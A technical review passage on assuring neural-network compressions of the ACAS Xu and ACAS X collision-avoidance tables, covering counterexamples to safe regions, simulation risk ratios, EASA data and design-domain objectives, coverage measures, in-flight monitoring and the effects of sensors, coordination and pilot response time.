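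Later research has continued to use these regions. The researchers who found unsafe advisories in six of eight VCAS networks took their control envelope from this line of work, and *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) uses the two versions of the condition as an example of transferring a proof from one model to another.

Jeannin and colleagues count a grid point as a counterexample if the table's advisory fails its condition while some other advisory passes. They found about 15 billion counterexamples, or 2.3% of all points if the pilot takes three seconds to respond and 2.4% if the pilot responds at once. The remaining points include some where no advisory passes, so they are not all safe.

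In one counterexample, the aircraft are 4,000 feet apart and closing at 180 feet per second. The intruder is 1,200 feet higher and descending at 3,000 feet per minute, while the ownship is climbing at the same rate. Without an advisory, they would cross in altitude before meeting and be about 1,020 feet apart vertically at the closest point. The table advises the ownship not to climb. The pilot levels off, and the intruder descends to within 67 feet of the ownship's altitude as they meet. The main cause was the table's poor estimate of the time until the aircraft met, which the developers began correcting.

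#### Advisories that the system can still correct

Many of the 15 billion counterexamples are less serious than this one because ACAS X often starts with a mild advisory and strengthens it later. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) therefore added a weaker condition, "safeable", which an advisory meets if a later advisory can still prevent the collision. The ranges below cover 16 combinations of pilot delay and acceleration.

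| Condition | Points checked | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| Safe if followed forever | About 196 billion | 14.8 to 15.5 billion |
| Safeable | About 649 billion | 32 to 899 million |

At most 0.14% of the points fail the second condition, but those failures matter more. In one of them, the aircraft are 1,500 feet apart, closing at only 90 feet per second, and both descending. The table advises the ownship to maintain its descent of 2,000 feet per minute. The strongest descent advisory available later is 2,500 feet per minute, which is too small a change to avoid the intruder, whereas an immediate advisory to climb would have worked.

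The conditions are sufficient for safety but not necessary, so some counterexamples are harmless. The model also assumes exact knowledge of both aircraft, assumes that the intruder flies straight, and leaves out the adjustments ACAS X makes to the scores in flight. The ACAS X team had already found one of the published faults independently through simulation. The comparison's main advantage over simulation is that it covers every grid point. The full comparison took about eight days on 480 processor cores.

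Jeannin and colleagues call their comparison a thorough test rather than a verification, because ACAS Xa interpolates between grid points. An advisory can have the best interpolated score in the middle of a cell even if it is not the best at any corner. ACAS Xu's horizontal tables use the nearest grid point instead, so this can't happen there. Engineers would still have to show that each advisory is safe for every state that rounds to its grid point, and develop new safe regions for turns.

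In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) drop the assumption that the intruder flies straight. They treat the encounter as a game in which each pilot decides independently, and prove that from certain regions the ownship can always avoid a collision. They still have to assume a limit on how sharply the intruder can manoeuvre.

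For a neural version, such results are best applied to the table itself, because a safety net would restore any bad advisory left in it. Jeannin and colleagues suggest, among other options, penalising advisories outside the safe regions when computing the table.

### Encounter simulations and risk ratios

Regulators have mainly relied on statistics to judge collision-avoidance systems. Kuchar (2005), in *Safety Analysis Methodology for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle (UAV) Collision Avoidance Systems*, describes an internationally accepted process that centres on a statistically valid estimate of how well the system avoids collisions. Engineers simulate a large set of encounters with and without the system and calculate

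risk ratio = P(near mid-air collision with the system) / P(near mid-air collision without it).

The encounters come from statistical models of air traffic. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which built most of the American models, requires them to use operational flight data, cover a representative period, and vary with region, airspace class and altitude. In 500,000 such encounters, the laboratory found a risk ratio of 1.59% for version 7.1 of TCAS II when both aircraft follow their advisories, compared with 1.61% for version 7.0. The newer version would therefore fail to prevent about one near mid-air collision in 63.

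Julian and colleagues report a near mid-air collision rate of 1.472 × 10⁻⁴ for the ACAS Xu table, which corresponds to about 1,472 collisions of this kind in 10 million encounters if all encounters have equal weight. Chance could move that count by about 75 either way, so the simulation measures the rate to within roughly 5% for that set of encounters. The rate is not a risk ratio, because Julian and colleagues give no rate for the same encounters without the system.

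A more serious uncertainty is whether the set represents the encounters that uncrewed aircraft will have. According to Stroeve, the designers of ACAS Xu had too few radar tracks of uncrewed aircraft, so they used encounter models fitted to crewed aircraft. A drone that flies back and forth over a field at 60 knots will not meet traffic in the same way as an airliner. The table adds no sampling error to the labels, but its validation depends on a sample drawn from crewed aircraft.

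The simulations also influence the design. Designers run a set of encounters, adjust the rewards, recompute the table and run the encounters again. Stroeve warns that this can fit the table to the simulator's simplifications, much as repeated use of a test set can spoil it for a neural network. One such simplification concerns altimeter errors. Analysts have usually simulated each encounter without them and added a random error to the final miss distance. In reality the error is present throughout and can change the advisories. When Stroeve put the errors into the simulation itself, the estimated probability of a near mid-air collision rose:

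| Encounters | TCAS II | ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|
| Straight flight | 0% | 0% |
| Horizontal turns only | 5.6% | 63% |
| Changes of vertical rate only | 8.0% | 20% |
| Both | 5.8% | 10% |

The increases are larger for ACAS Xa in every set with turns or changes of vertical rate. Stroeve suggests, as one possible explanation, that designers tuned its rewards using simulations that handled altimeter errors the old way, which may have made it less robust. The encounters did not reflect how often each type occurs, so the percentages can't be used to estimate risk in service. The results do support the recommendation that a regulator should use simulations independent of the designers' own.

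Stroeve also found a fault in ACAS Xu's guidance for staying well clear of traffic, which draws on the collision-avoidance tables. In one encounter, two drones fly at 110 knots on courses 45 degrees apart, and the remote pilot of one follows the guidance with a 12-second delay. That drone turns back and forth without getting past the other. They stay 1.4 km apart, which is not a near mid-air collision, so a risk ratio would not reveal the problem.

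### EASA's data objectives applied to the table

Objective DM-07 in Issue 02 requires the applicant to verify the data throughout data preparation. The table below compares what EASA expects with what a compressed ACAS Xu can provide.

| Quality | What EASA expects | The lookup table as training data |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | A review against the requirements and the design domain, for instance by dividing the input space into boxes and counting the data points in each | Scores at every grid point |
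| Representativeness | Independent samples that follow the right distribution | Spacing chosen by the designers, unrelated to how often encounters occur |
| Correctness | A search for errors and bias from sensors, sampling, cleaning, labelling and reliance on a single source | Exact labels, all from a single source |
| Traceability | A reproducible path from the data sets back to the source | A path back to the distributed files |
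| Independence | No data point shared between the test set and the other sets | Often the same points in every set |

Because the grid is uneven, a network that matches the table at 98% of grid points may match it in a larger or smaller share of real encounters. A safety net that corrects every mismatch avoids this problem.

For traceability, EASA allows an applicant to treat a later stage as the origin of data from outside its company, provided the applicant explains how the supplier managed the data up to that point. An applicant could therefore start from RTCA's files without having the rewards. The validation of the ACAS Xu standard, which is outside the learning process, would then have to justify the rewards.

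#### Training and testing on the same points

Julian and colleagues trained their first network on all 120 million grid points and measured its error on the same points. The recent HCAS and VCAS safety-net study also used whole tables for both training and testing. For safety-related applications, EASA says the test set should share no data points with the training and validation sets. It may accept some overlap at low criticality, but collision avoidance is a poor candidate for that exception.

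The rule exists because a network can memorise its training data and fail on new inputs. A system that rounds every state to the grid never gives the network a new input, so its engineers want it to memorise the table. Their exhaustive check serves the rule's purpose but breaks its wording. They could satisfy both by training on four-fifths of the grid points, testing on the rest, and then sweeping the whole grid to build the safety net. The safety net would probably be larger, since the network would have learned from fewer states.

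The rule matters more for networks that receive unrounded states, like the 45 public ones. In flight, almost every input to these networks lies between grid points, and tests on the grid don't measure how the networks behave there. Engineers can sample new states between the grid points and label each one from the nearest grid point, which satisfies the wording of the rule. Many of these tests would be nearly worthless, because a state one foot away from a training point has the same label and almost the same inputs. The useful tests lie about halfway between grid points with different advisories, where the table's advisory changes and the network may switch too early or too late.

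#### The exception for surrogate models

A surrogate model approximates another model while using fewer computing resources, and a network that compresses the ACAS Xu table fits that description. EASA prefers test data from the real world, with synthetic data as a supplement, but it allows all the data for a surrogate model, including the test set, to come from a "high-fidelity model".

An applicant could use this exception to test a compressed ACAS Xu without recordings of real encounters. The exception concerns only where the data come from, so it does not permit overlap between the training and test sets. It also requires the source to be faithful. The table is a perfect source for what ACAS Xu advises, but an applicant who claims the advice is safe needs separate evidence, such as simulations and comparisons with safe regions.

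### When the data are images

In 2019 and 2020, EASA and Daedalean studied a camera-based system that guides an aircraft towards a runway. In 2020 and 2021, they studied another that detects other aircraft. EASA cautions that the first study relied on certain assumptions and a single use case. In the second study, Cima and colleagues state that nobody can guarantee performance on unseen data unless the inputs in service follow the distribution identified during development.

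Suppose a runway detector fails on 1% of daytime images and 30% of night images. If 1% of the test images are night images, its measured error is 1.3%. If an airline then makes 20% of its landings at night, the error in service is 6.8%. The network has not changed, so every proof about it still holds. A generalisation bound would not have predicted the higher error, because it assumes that test and in-service images come from the same distribution.

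Such samples can be small. In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel used 500 synthetic flight-simulator images of four airports and about 50 real frames from online videos for a runway-sign reader built by NASA and the Technical University of Munich. They aimed only at level D, and they treated the training data as the network's requirements, verifying them by review as they would written requirements.

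Dmitriev and colleagues shuffled the synthetic images at random and set aside 30%, or 150, for testing. If each image counts as one independent trial, Hoeffding's inequality with δ = 0.05 allows the true error rate to be up to 11 percentage points higher than the measured one. For the 50 real frames, the margin is 19 points. These margins are optimistic for new airports because the training and test sets show the same four airports, and possibly the same signs from different viewpoints. No image appears in both sets, so the split satisfies EASA's rule on shared data points, but it does not test the network at an airport it was not trained on. A stricter split would keep all the images from one airport for testing.

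#### Ways to judge whether a sample is representative

For simple quantities such as altitude or time of day, EASA suggests standard statistical tests that compare the data with the expected distribution. It warns that these may be too shallow for images, because nobody can list every possible background. For richer data it draws on the first Daedalean study and on its MLEAP research project:

- **Principal component analysis** projects the data onto two or three dimensions so that engineers can look for clusters and gaps.
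- **Entropy analysis** measures how complex the samples are and points to complex regions that may have too few of them.
- **Similarity analysis** compares data sets with each other, for example the test set with the training set.
- **A distribution discriminator** is a function that estimates how likely it is that a data set comes from the intended distribution.

Principal component analysis, similarity analysis and discriminators can reveal an imbalance in the data but cannot prove that there is none. Principal component analysis discards most dimensions, and a gap may lie in one of those. If neither the training set nor the test set contains any snow, a similarity analysis will show that they match. Verifying a discriminator requires examples from outside the distribution, and engineers can only supply the kinds they have thought of.

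All of these methods also need some independent knowledge of what happens in service, which EASA calls one of the major difficulties in judging completeness. MLEAP concluded that the assessment has to be made case by case with several methods and usually takes extensive expert work and judgement. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), a NASA report intended to inform the FAA, also calls for data that are representative, relevant, complete and accurate, but does not settle how much evidence is enough.

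#### What a proof around one image covers

The usual proof about an image network shows that it is robust, meaning that changing each colour value of an image x by up to ε does not change the class the network assigns. The runway-sign network takes 128 × 128 × 3 = 49,152 colour values, each between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.01, the proof covers every pattern of faint noise on that image, far more than any test could cover.

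The proof covers little beyond small pixel noise. If a white runway marking has a brightness of 0.9 and the asphalt 0.3, moving the camera by a single pixel changes the values along the marking's edge by 0.6, sixty times the tolerance of 0.01. The proof also establishes only that the network's answer stays the same, not that it is right. If the network fails to detect the runway in the original image x, a successful proof shows that it fails to detect it in all the noisy versions too.

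A proof of robustness around an input depends on that input but not on how engineers chose it. Engineers could prove robustness around 10,000 images taken on clear days, and every proof would remain valid even if the aircraft flew only at night. More proofs of the same kind would not cover night flight unless someone first collected night images.

A larger tolerance would not solve the problem either. Turning the daytime image into a night one might lower the marking's brightness from 0.9 to 0.1, which requires an ε of at least 0.8. But an ε of 0.3 would already include an image in which the marking and the asphalt both have a brightness of 0.6, making the marking invisible. A network that passed the proof would wrongly report the marking in that image.

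## Claims about the operational domain

Every proof about a network covers a set of inputs, X, that somebody has chosen. It protects an aircraft only if

every state x that the aircraft meets in service lies in X.

The verifier checks the network only for inputs in a specified set X. Whether real encounters stay within X depends on air traffic and on how people use the system, so no calculation on the network's weights can establish it. If an encounter falls outside X, the proof remains valid but gives no information about what the network will advise.

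### From the system's domain to the network's

EASA asks applicants to define the conditions of use at two levels. The operational domain covers the whole system and includes geography, weather and operating limits. The operational design domain covers only the learned component, in enough detail for engineers to choose data and tests. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2025) note in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that the car industry uses "operational design domain" for the system-level idea.

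An applicant derives the design domain in roughly these steps:

1. Describe who will use the system, for which tasks and in which scenarios, including some in which the system does not perform as expected.
2. Define the operational domain that these scenarios require.
3. Identify the component's own parameters and trace them to the system's conditions where possible. Some exist only at this level, such as a camera's contrast or the blur that vibration causes.
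4. Set a range for each parameter, and record where one range depends on another.
5. Have experts in the system and the component review the parameters, ranges and dependencies (objective DA-07).

The applicant may repeat these steps as training shows where the model performs well. EASA allows the design domain to be narrower than the operational domain, so that it leaves out conditions in which the model does not meet its requirements. The aircraft may still fly in those conditions, so some other part of the system then has to handle them. Occasionally a range may be wider than the system needs, because the extra data improve the model.

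In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) offer what they call the first rigorous characterisation of operational design domains for aviation. They contrast their approach with the one used for self-driving cars, where engineers develop the domain from scenarios.

For HCAS and VCAS, Christensen and colleagues adopt an operational domain from earlier work. The aircraft fly in European Class C airspace, and all carry ADS-B equipment, which broadcasts their position. The system assumes no coordination with the intruder, and the pilot judges whether an advisory is safe before following it. None of these conditions is an input to the networks. An intruder without ADS-B would violate the equipment condition, but no input would go out of range because the networks would receive no data about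 that aircraft.

### The ranges for ACAS Xu

The table compares three domains for horizontal advisories. The HCAS figures describe the public code, which Christensen and colleagues compare with the published standard. In the original HCAS paper, the intruder's speed was 185 feet per second. The 45 public networks are those that Bak and Tran analysed.

| Quantity | HCAS | 45 public networks | Published standard |
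|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0 to 56,000 ft | 0 to 60,760 ft | Up to about 85,000 ft head-on |
| Bearing and relative heading | Full circle | Full circle | Full circle |
| Ownship speed | 200 ft/s | 100 to 1,200 ft/s | 0 to 1,013 ft/s (600 knots) |
| Intruder speed | 200 ft/s | 0 to 1,200 ft/s | 0 to 1,013 ft/s (600 knots) |
| Highest closing speed | 400 ft/s | 2,400 ft/s | 2,025 ft/s |
| Previous advisory | 5 values | 5 values | Turn direction, target track, reversals and coordination |

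The fixed speed is the largest gap. Two HCAS aircraft that meet head-on take 140 seconds to cover 56,000 feet. At the standard's highest closing speed, they would take 28 seconds to cover that distance and 42 seconds to cover 85,000 feet, so the shorter range would cut the warning time by a third in the fastest encounters. The 45 networks have a gap at low speeds. They start at an ownship speed of 100 feet per second, or 59 knots, so they don't cover a survey drone flying at 40 knots, which is within the standard's domain.

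VCAS comes closer to its standard, the one for ACAS Xa. It covers relative altitudes up to 8,000 feet either way, compared with 10,000 in the standard, and vertical rates up to 6,000 feet per minute, compared with 10,000. Its time horizon is 40 seconds instead of about 60.

Christensen and colleagues estimate that a full ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion states for each combination of time and previous advisory. That is about 22,000 times the 53,792 states in the HCAS grid. The estimate is rough because HCAS has only one speed, so it doesn't show how finely to divide the speed range. The standard's own tables are much coarser, each with nearly 90 million states across all the time values.

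An exhaustive check would be feasible even with 1.2 billion states. At the rates Jia and Rinard measured for networks with rounded inputs, one processor core would check them all in 9 to 20 minutes. Larger networks would take longer, but the calculation is easy to divide among many cores.

#### When the domain decides whether a collision counts

In the most alarming collision that Bak and Tran found, the jet overtaking the drone was flying at 652 knots, which is within the 45 networks' domain but above the standard's speed limit. The jet in another of their four published examples flew at 659 knots. An applicant could therefore remove both collisions from the evidence by adopting the standard's speed limit, without changing the networks' weights.

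Dependencies between input ranges can exclude more encounters. According to Christensen and colleagues, the closing speed expected under the standards is at most 400 knots when an intruder approaches from behind and 566 knots when it approaches from the side. The jet overtook the drone at about 584 knots, so this rule would exclude that encounter too. Separate ranges for speed and heading cannot express the rule, because it depends on several inputs together.

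These limits are only as reliable as the traffic data and assumptions behind them. The 600-knot limit applies to ground speed, so an airliner flying at 480 knots through the air with a 150-knot tailwind exceeds it. Narrowing the domain would also not exclude the slowest of the four encounters, because those two aircraft could not have closed at more than 297 knots, whatever their headings.

A company that moves a verified network to another aircraft or another kind of airspace may need a new proof, even though the weights are the same. EASA requires an impact assessment for any reuse of a trained model and warns that a different domain can lead to inaccurate results.

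### Input ranges or operating conditions

Engineers have defined the domain of the same collision-avoidance system in two ways. EASA's MLEAP project defined it for ACAS Xu and HCAS as a list of numeric ranges for the network's inputs. Werner and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, started from the system's users, tasks and surroundings and recorded the domain in tables. According to Christensen and colleagues, this domain includes weather, time of day and the pilot's reaction time. Werner and colleagues applied their method to PyCASX, a collision-avoidance system with compressed tables, and report a more detailed design domain than others had produced for the same use.

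Numeric ranges translate directly into the set X that a verifier needs. They leave out any condition the network does not receive as an input, including some that matter most for a whole encounter. For example, Julian and Kochenderfer's proof for VCAS failed when the pilot could take three seconds to respond, even though every input could still be within its range.

A list of operating conditions can include the pilot's delay, but it doesn't define a set of inputs for the verifier to search. "Daylight, light wind and a response within three seconds" does not specify any distances or speeds. Weather also affects an ACAS Xu network only indirectly, for example through the aircraft's motion and the quality of its sensor data, whereas rain directly changes the images that a camera-based network receives.

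Christensen and colleagues treat the two domains as equivalent in the aspects relevant to their work and use the numeric one. That is reasonable for proving that a network agrees with a table, because the pilot's delay does not affect the table's entries, but it would be wrong for a claim that the aircraft stay apart. An approval needs both kinds of condition, and each has to appear in the evidence that depends on it. Speeds belong in the verifier's input set, the pilot's delay in the model of the aircraft's motion, and ADS-B in the equipment requirements.

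### How engineers measure coverage

Under objective DM-08, which comes late in the process, the applicant reassesses the design domain and confirms that the test data cover all of it "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness". EASA does not say what level is necessary. For the network's performance, LM-16 and its counterpart for the installed component, IMP-12, call for coverage of all pairs of parameters, but neither specifies how finely to divide each parameter.

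Covering all pairs can take surprisingly few tests. Divide each of an ACAS Xu network's five inputs into 11 intervals, numbered 0 to 10. For every a and b from 0 to 10, run one test in the intervals

(a, b, a + b, a + 2b, a + 3b),

keeping only the remainder after dividing each number by 11. These 121 tests include every combination of intervals for every pair of inputs. But the five inputs have 11⁵ = 161,051 combinations altogether, so the tests reach one in 1,331 of them. Each distance interval is also about 5,500 feet wide, and a single test stands for all of it.

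Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) review several other measures, which have their own weaknesses, in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*. One uses the smallest convex shape around the test points and compares it with the domain. For five inputs, 32 tests at the corners would score 100% even though none were in the interior. Another places a sphere around each test point, but the result depends heavily on the chosen radius and can exceed 100%. The ForMuLA project on bearing life divided the domain into subspaces and checked that each contained enough examples. It demonstrated this method on only two categories, mission pattern and operating environment, and judged the result by eye.

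#### A method for checking every combination

Stefani and colleagues propose a stricter test, in which every relevant combination of all the parameters must contain at least one test. Since the number of combinations grows very quickly, most of the method consists of reducing it:

1. Group parameters that describe similar conditions, such as the type and intensity of precipitation.
2. Work out how the remaining parameters depend on each other, and whether each dependency follows from physics or has to be estimated from data.
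3. Use the dependencies to remove combinations that cannot occur or cannot lead to a conflict. Removing combinations merely because they are unlikely requires the regulator's agreement.
4. Divide each remaining range into bins, with finer bins where the parameter matters more for safety.
5. Count the combinations of bins that contain at least one test. List the empty ones, run new scenarios there and count again.

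If B is the set of combinations left after step 3, the measure is

coverage = (combinations in B with at least one test) / (all combinations in B),

and the applicant has finished only when it equals 1.

The test of the method on VCAS used 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations. The grid had 100 bins for relative altitude, 32 for each aircraft's vertical rate, 60 for time and 9 for the previous advisory. The test needed no grouping, and within each parameter, all bins had the same width.

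| Stage | Combinations | Containing data | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five variables | 55,296,000 | – | – |
| One bin each for intruder's vertical rate and previous advisory | 192,000 | 6,455 | 3.36% |
| After removing impossible and harmless encounters | 76,416 | 2,001 | 2.62% |

The low figures are expected because the simulations were not designed for coverage. The amount of data is a poor measure of coverage, since each occupied combination at the second stage contained about 305 rows on average. The most useful output is the list of 74,415 combinations that still need a scenario.

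#### What the reductions leave out

The first of the two removal rules uses the fastest vertical rate in the case study, 3,200 feet per minute. With τ seconds left, a level intruder can be a threat only if the difference in altitude is at most

min(1,500, 100 + 53.3τ) feet.

At 10 seconds the limit is 633 feet. This rule is sound for level intruders because it allows for anything the ownship might do. The general formula from Stefani and colleagues also allows for an intruder that climbs or descends. If the intruder could do so at 3,200 feet per minute, the limit at 10 seconds would be 1,167 feet.

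The second rule removes encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically, on the grounds that they are not critical. This is a mistake for an advisory system, because a bad advisory can turn a safe encounter into a collision. Suppose the intruder is 400 feet above and level, the ownship is descending at 500 feet per minute, and 20 seconds remain. Without an advisory, the ownship passes about 570 feet below. If the network wrongly advises a climb at 1,500 feet per minute and the ownship responds at once with a quarter of a g, it ends up about 30 feet above the intruder's altitude. The rule would remove this encounter from the required tests. Bak and Tran's jet encounter was a similar failure in the horizontal plane.

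Merging the nine previous advisories into one bin is also hard to justify for VCAS. Stefani and colleagues argue that the previous advisory only keeps the advice consistent and does not describe the geometry of the encounter, but it also determines which network VCAS runs. One test in a merged bin therefore exercises one network and leaves the other eight untested in that bin. Teuber and colleagues found that such networks can differ in safety.

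The claim that the method preserves all safety-relevant combinations is therefore too strong for this case study. The procedure is still useful because it requires an applicant to write down each exclusion, so a reviewer can challenge it. Stefani and colleagues present the case study as a demonstration of the process, not as evidence about VCAS. The case study's altitude range of ±1,500 feet is less than a fifth of the range in the public VCAS code.

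They also acknowledge that a covered bin shows only that somebody ran a test there, not that the network behaved correctly. For small networks, a proof can account for every point in a bin, as Julian and Kochenderfer's cell-by-cell analysis of VCAS did. Counting tests is more useful for simulations of the complete system, which a verifier cannot handle.

### Parameters that nobody listed

A program calculates coverage from the parameters, ranges and bins that engineers supply, so it cannot detect a parameter they left out. If nobody lists the pilot's response delay, the program can report 100% coverage from simulations in which every pilot responds immediately.

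Whether the list of relevant variables is known to be complete depends on the claim. For a claim about one advisory from an ACAS Xu network, the list is complete because the five inputs and the choice of network determine the output. Whether the aircraft stay apart also depends on the intruder's manoeuvres, the wind, the pilot and any third aircraft, and no theorem establishes that this longer list is complete.

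For a camera system, even a claim about a single output has this problem. The design domain might list brightness, blur, weather and distance to the runway, but thousands of images share the same four values. One might show a road that looks like a runway. EASA acknowledges that engineers have to define some parameters by their meaning, especially in computer vision.

Tests can sometimes reveal a missing parameter. If two simulated encounters fall in the same combination of narrow bins but one ends in a near mid-air collision and the other in a wide miss, an unlisted parameter may explain the difference. Tests can reveal such a parameter only if it varies in the simulations. The main safeguard is the expert review under DA-07, which relies on judgement and can miss a condition that none of the reviewers has met.

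### Detecting that the aircraft has left the domain

Because no review can guarantee that the aircraft will stay within its domain, EASA also requires monitoring in flight. The system should check that its inputs are within the design domain (EXP-05), that its outputs are within their performance limits (EXP-06) and that its confidence in those outputs is high enough (EXP-07). It should also record the results (EXP-08).

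Checking the input ranges for an ACAS Xu network takes two comparisons per input, and engineers can develop and verify that code under DO-178C like any other software. The check has to come before any rounding. The HCAS grid has a single speed, so rounding to it would treat an intruder at 1,000 feet per second as one at 200, and the system would give the table's advisory for the wrong encounter. A range check cannot detect a faulty sensor reading that is within the permitted range.

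EXP-05 covers the distribution of inputs as well as their ranges, and the distribution is harder to monitor. One intruder from behind is normal, but a drone that meets half its traffic from behind may be flying in airspace its designers did not plan for. Telling the difference takes many encounters, so this check suits records from a whole fleet better than a decision within seconds. EASA gives this kind of drift in the input distribution as an example of what the applicant should look for in data from daily operations.

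Monitoring the output in flight is difficult because the system has no correct advisory to compare it with unless it also carries the table. In the ACAS Xu networks, a large gap between the two best scores does not show that the advisory is probably right, because the asymmetric training penalty widened this gap.

There is little evidence on how well such monitors work. EASA suggests no method for EXP-05 or EXP-06 and sets no minimum detection rate, and the studies of ACAS Xu networks concentrate on behaviour inside the domain. For a simple range check, a proof that the code is correct could be enough. For a camera, an applicant would need to measure how often the monitor misses an unfamiliar image and how often it rejects a normal one. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses fewer than one in 1,000 unfamiliar images, the applicant would need to test it on about 3,000 independent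 images from outside the domain without a miss. The result would apply only to the kinds of unfamiliar image in the test, which engineers would have to think of beforehand.

Even if the alarm is reliable, the system's response to it must be safe. If ACAS Xu stopped giving advice whenever an intruder exceeded 600 knots, aircraft would get no advice in some of the encounters that leave the least time to react.

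## Claims about the rest of the system, and the joined safety argument

A proof about an ACAS Xu network covers how the network turns the numbers that describe an encounter into five scores. In flight, sensors and tracking software estimate those numbers, other software turns the scores into an advisory, and a remote pilot or autopilot flies it. A fault at any of these points can lead to a collision even if the network has every property that a verifier proved. The table lists what must be true of each part for a proof about the network to help keep aircraft apart.

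| Part of the system | What must be true | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance sensors | They detect the intruder and measure its position well enough | Performance standards, flight tests |
| Tracking | The network's inputs describe the real encounter | Simulations with sensor errors, flight tests |
| Advisory selection | Later steps do not replace the network's advisory with a worse one | Ordinary software verification, simulations |
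| Coordination | The other aircraft does not manoeuvre into the same space | Shared standards, simulations with both aircraft equipped |
| Pilot or autopilot | The ownship makes the advised turn in time | Trials with pilots, operational evaluations |

### From the sensors to the network's inputs

ACAS Xu can locate an intruder from its ADS-B broadcasts, by interrogating its transponder, or with an air-to-air radar. Sydney Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) explain in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that the time a transponder takes to reply gives the distance, while the bearing comes from differences in the signal's strength and phase, which are harder to measure. Bearing errors tend to persist from one reading to the next, so averaging over a few seconds does not remove them. ADS-B can improve on this because it uses satellite navigation, but its broadcasts are unencrypted, and the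 avionics company Sagetech notes that an aircraft needs its own interrogator to validate them. A glider without a transponder may be visible only to radar or a camera.

Stroeve gives 76 feet as the standard deviation of the combined altimeter error of two aircraft. If the errors follow a normal distribution, two aircraft 50 feet apart vertically will appear to be more than 100 feet apart about 28% of the time. Altimeter error also affects the horizontal networks, because the time left until loss of vertical separation determines which network runs. A system that relied on a single altitude estimate could run a network to which the relevant proof does not apply. ACAS Xu reduces this risk by averaging scores over several possible states, but the proofs cover one state at a time.

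Small sensor errors can also have large effects. In one of Stroeve's simulations, two descending aircraft have ACAS Xa, but only one pilot follows its advisories. Without sensor errors, the system first advises that pilot to keep descending, then reverses to a climb after five seconds, and the aircraft pass 1,376 feet apart vertically. With sensor errors, it sometimes advises a faster descent instead, and a near mid-air collision follows. Across the straight-line encounters where at least one run ended in a near mid-air collision, the vertical miss distances clustered below 200 feet and around 1,300 feet, so a safety margin of a few hundred feet would not cover the difference.

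Developers use flight tests to check the sensors and the simulators. The ACAS Xa team flew 279 scripted encounters, and a later nine-month evaluation in normal operations showed that the tracking algorithms needed adjusting. Sagetech ran three flight test events with a prototype of ACAS Xr, the version for helicopters and similar aircraft. In the first two, a ScanEagle and a small Skyfish drone flew planned encounters with a crewed aircraft, mainly to evaluate surveillance with radar tracks.

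Such tests are too few to establish a low failure rate. Even if 279 independent, representative encounters had all gone well, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1% at 95% confidence. Katz and colleagues say developmental flight tests are not meant to demonstrate rigorous safety performance. Regulators depend on simulation to demonstrate it, and the flights help show whether the simulator is realistic. For ACAS Xa, the European research programme SESAR simulated encounters equivalent to several years of radar data.

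### From the scores to an advisory

ACAS X adds "online costs" to the scores in flight, for example to discourage descents near the ground. If there are several intruders, it takes each advisory's worst score across all of them and picks the advisory whose worst score is best. Suppose one intruder is on the left and another on the right, with these scores:

| | Turn left | No turn | Turn right |
|---|---|---|---|
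| Intruder on the left | −100 | −20 | −5 |
| Intruder on the right | −5 | −20 | −100 |
| Worst score | −100 | −20 | −100 |

The system would advise a turn for either intruder alone, but it advises no turn when both are present. This may be the right decision, but it means that proving the network never advises "clear of conflict" in either encounter does not prove the same of the system's advisory when both intruders are present.

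Coordination can also change the advisory. When both aircraft have a collision-avoidance system, the one with the lower transponder address chooses first and sends the other a message such as "Do Not Turn Left". The receiving system adds a large penalty to every forbidden advisory and picks the permitted one with the best score. If that is not the network's top choice, a proof that the top choice matches the table's does not cover it.

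For climbs and descents, the aircraft only need to go in opposite directions. Turns are more complicated because two aircraft that meet head-on should both turn right or both turn left, while an aircraft overtaking another should turn the opposite way from it. ACAS Xu uses a separate optimised table to choose the message. A proof about the advisory network doesn't cover that table or the code that uses it, so an applicant would have to verify them too.

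According to Katz and colleagues, TCAS reduces the risk of a mid-air collision by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft has it, and by a factor of about 62 when both have it and follow their advisories. Equipping the second aircraft therefore cuts the remaining risk by a further factor of nearly 8.

### How quickly the aircraft responds

According to *Remote pilot modelling for evaluation of ACAS Xu* (Stroeve, Villanueva-Cañizares and Dean, 2023), the expected response time in the ACAS Xu standard is within 5 seconds for an initial advisory and within 2.5 seconds for a later one in the same dimension. Detect-and-avoid standards allow another 2.5 seconds for the equipment: one second each for the downlink and uplink, and half a second for the display.

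For example, an ownship might be flying at 200 feet per second when, 20 seconds before a head-on collision, it gets an advisory to turn at 3 degrees per second. By the time the aircraft meet, it has moved sideways by (v/ω)(1 − cos ωt), where v is its speed, ω the turn rate and t the time spent turning.

| Pilot's response | Link and display | Time spent turning | Sideways movement |
|---|---|---|---|
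| Immediate | None | 20 s | 1,910 ft |
| 5 s | 2.5 s | 12.5 s | 790 ft |
| 10 s | 2.5 s | 7.5 s | 290 ft |

With the slowest response, the aircraft pass within 500 feet of each other, although the advisory is the same in all three cases.

Some real pilots are this slow. In simulator trials of an early ACAS Xu, pilots took 2.8 seconds on average to respond, but individual times ranged from under 1 second to more than 10. They complied with 94% of vertical advisories and 94% of initial turn advisories. But from the fourth update onwards, they complied with fewer than half of the turn advisories, apparently because there were so many. Turn advisories come from the horizontal tables that the networks compress.

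Stroeve found that pilot performance typically had the largest effect on the probability of a near mid-air collision in crewed aircraft, much larger than the difference between TCAS II and ACAS Xa. A slow response can be worse than none. In one encounter, the aircraft passed 659 feet apart when both pilots responded normally and 450 feet apart when one ignored the advisories, but had a near mid-air collision when that pilot responded slowly.

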